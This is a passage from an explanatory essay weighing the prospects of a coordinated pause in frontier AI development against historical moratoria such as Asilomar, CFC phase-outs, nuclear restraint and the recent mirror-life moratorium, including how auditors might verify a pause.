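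The small number of actors looks like the most promising condition for an AI pause. Half a dozen laboratories matter at the frontier, far fewer than the companies in the chemical industry. But Amodei puts the leading American laboratories no more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose its place during a pause as long as the biologists'. According to Fudan University, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that one laboratory's pause would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 took a similar view, asking for tools to pace development rather than for any company to slow down immediately (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the reply of the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." The record partly supports him, because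 several companies have stopped alone, but it also suggests that if one AI company stopped, its rivals would continue development.

The legal position is almost the reverse of DuPont's in 1986. The US government has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The laboratories make the same argument about each other. The obstacle is more political than practical if the AI Futures Project is right that the US government could impose a pause with little preparation. Politics can change quickly after a disaster. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a commentary from the *Financial Times*, says that Britain began to regulate medicines properly in the 1960s, after the drug thalidomide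 had caused great harm.

Training is much harder to observe than petrol sales or chemicals in blood. The AI Futures Project proposes sending in auditors with the access of a trusted employee, to confirm that computers said to be serving customers are doing so. Even then, a company could generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards, or pay an outside firm to produce data. Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since many experiments do both. The proposed answer is to make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then be giving it to its competitors. But companies might also keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make those experiments less useful.

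### Precedents for hope and for doubt

NPR's *Planet Money* presented Asilomar as a possible model for AI in October 2026. Fountain's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. That description fits both races, and the biologists did solve the problem. But they had no product to sell, and they put off two types of experiment for a few months while continuing the rest of their work. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) adds that in the 1970s scientists raised the alarm about their own techniques, whereas now the warnings come from technology magnates. It is easier to suspect magnates of a commercial motive, even when their warnings are right.

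Matthijs Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog in 2022, surveyed cases well beyond Asilomar. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and the United States also dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas concluded that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would expect if states simply followed their interests. In one of his few commercial examples, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

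Most of Maas's cases involve states and weapons that had no paying customers, so they are better evidence about restraint by governments than by companies. He warned against too much optimism. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weaker or absent in AI. Since then, AI companies have sold each generation of models while building the next, so AI clearly does not meet the first condition.

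The main argument for doubt is that "commercial rivals rarely hold back", as Homeland Security Newswire put it, though it allowed that scientific rivals might. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The case is good evidence that competition can corrupt a company's judgement of its own product, but it is less useful on moratoria because Boeing never promised to stop anything. DuPont, 3M and Amazon did hold back, though from products they could afford to lose.

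The Irish Times commentary supports a slowdown but expects the AI companies to be "unable to contain themselves". OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay of pretraining show that this was somewhat too pessimistic about individual companies, though it has so far been right about the industry. The commentary also describes a proposal by two former US Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, for a presidential working group on AI. A similar group on financial markets has let competitors meet under government supervision without antitrust concerns. If such a group worked for AI, companies could at least discuss a joint pause openly, which none of them can safely do now.

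### Mirror life

Biologists have recently renounced another line of research, which had not yet produced anything dangerous. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural DNA is right-handed, and natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on molecules fitting together, so they might fail against it. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues called for a broad discussion of the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. They and others argued that nobody should create such organisms without convincing evidence that the organisms would be safe.

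Some of them were giving up their own plans. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, and that a $3 million federal grant in 2019 had paid for work towards mirror cells. The group's condition for ending the pause puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to resume, whereas Ethyl's representatives insisted in 1925 that the burden lay with their opponents.

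A commentary in Mint reports that the moratorium has held so far and gives five conditions for its success:

- Researchers in the field accepted that nobody could contain the damage.
- Investors had put no money into it.
- So few people worked on it that they could reach an agreement.
- No government was relying on winning a race to build it.
- The leading researchers were willing to give up their own projects.

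It argues that AI fails all five. This is hard to dispute on money and states, since investors have put enormous sums into frontier models and the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a national priority. AI researchers also disagree about the danger, and most laboratories believe they can control what they build.

It is less clear whether AI meets the other two conditions. The AI community is large and divided, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, and those are the ones that would have to stop. Among the pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, had urged caution without effect, and Mint argues that the laboratories' founders mattered more. In September 2026 several laboratory leaders asked for a slower pace, but none offered to abandon the work, so AI has moved towards the condition on pioneers but has not met it.

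Mint suggests that the moratorium might have failed if any of the five conditions had been missing, but one success cannot show that all of them are necessary. The biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments although most of Berg's committee thought the risk small or nonexistent. Nearly the whole world gave up CFCs even though large producers had factories and customers for them, but it took a treaty. Restraint may therefore require the absence of commercial capital when it rests on persuasion alone, but not when it is backed by law.

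The mirror-life moratorium has also not faced a hard test. Nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium, so the scientists gave up a distant prospect and no sales. Supporters of the moratorium warned in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint "is not enough". They say it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined bad actor once the technology becomes feasible, so they want durable policy in place before then.

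The Mint commentary does find the precedent useful for narrow parts of AI, such as systems that design biological agents autonomously. A laboratory could refuse to build that capability without giving up its main product. For AI as a whole, the commentary favours capability testing, transparency about how models perform after release, and more skilled regulators. It also argues that a broad pause would slow the research in biology and ecology that helps people recognise dangers like mirror life.
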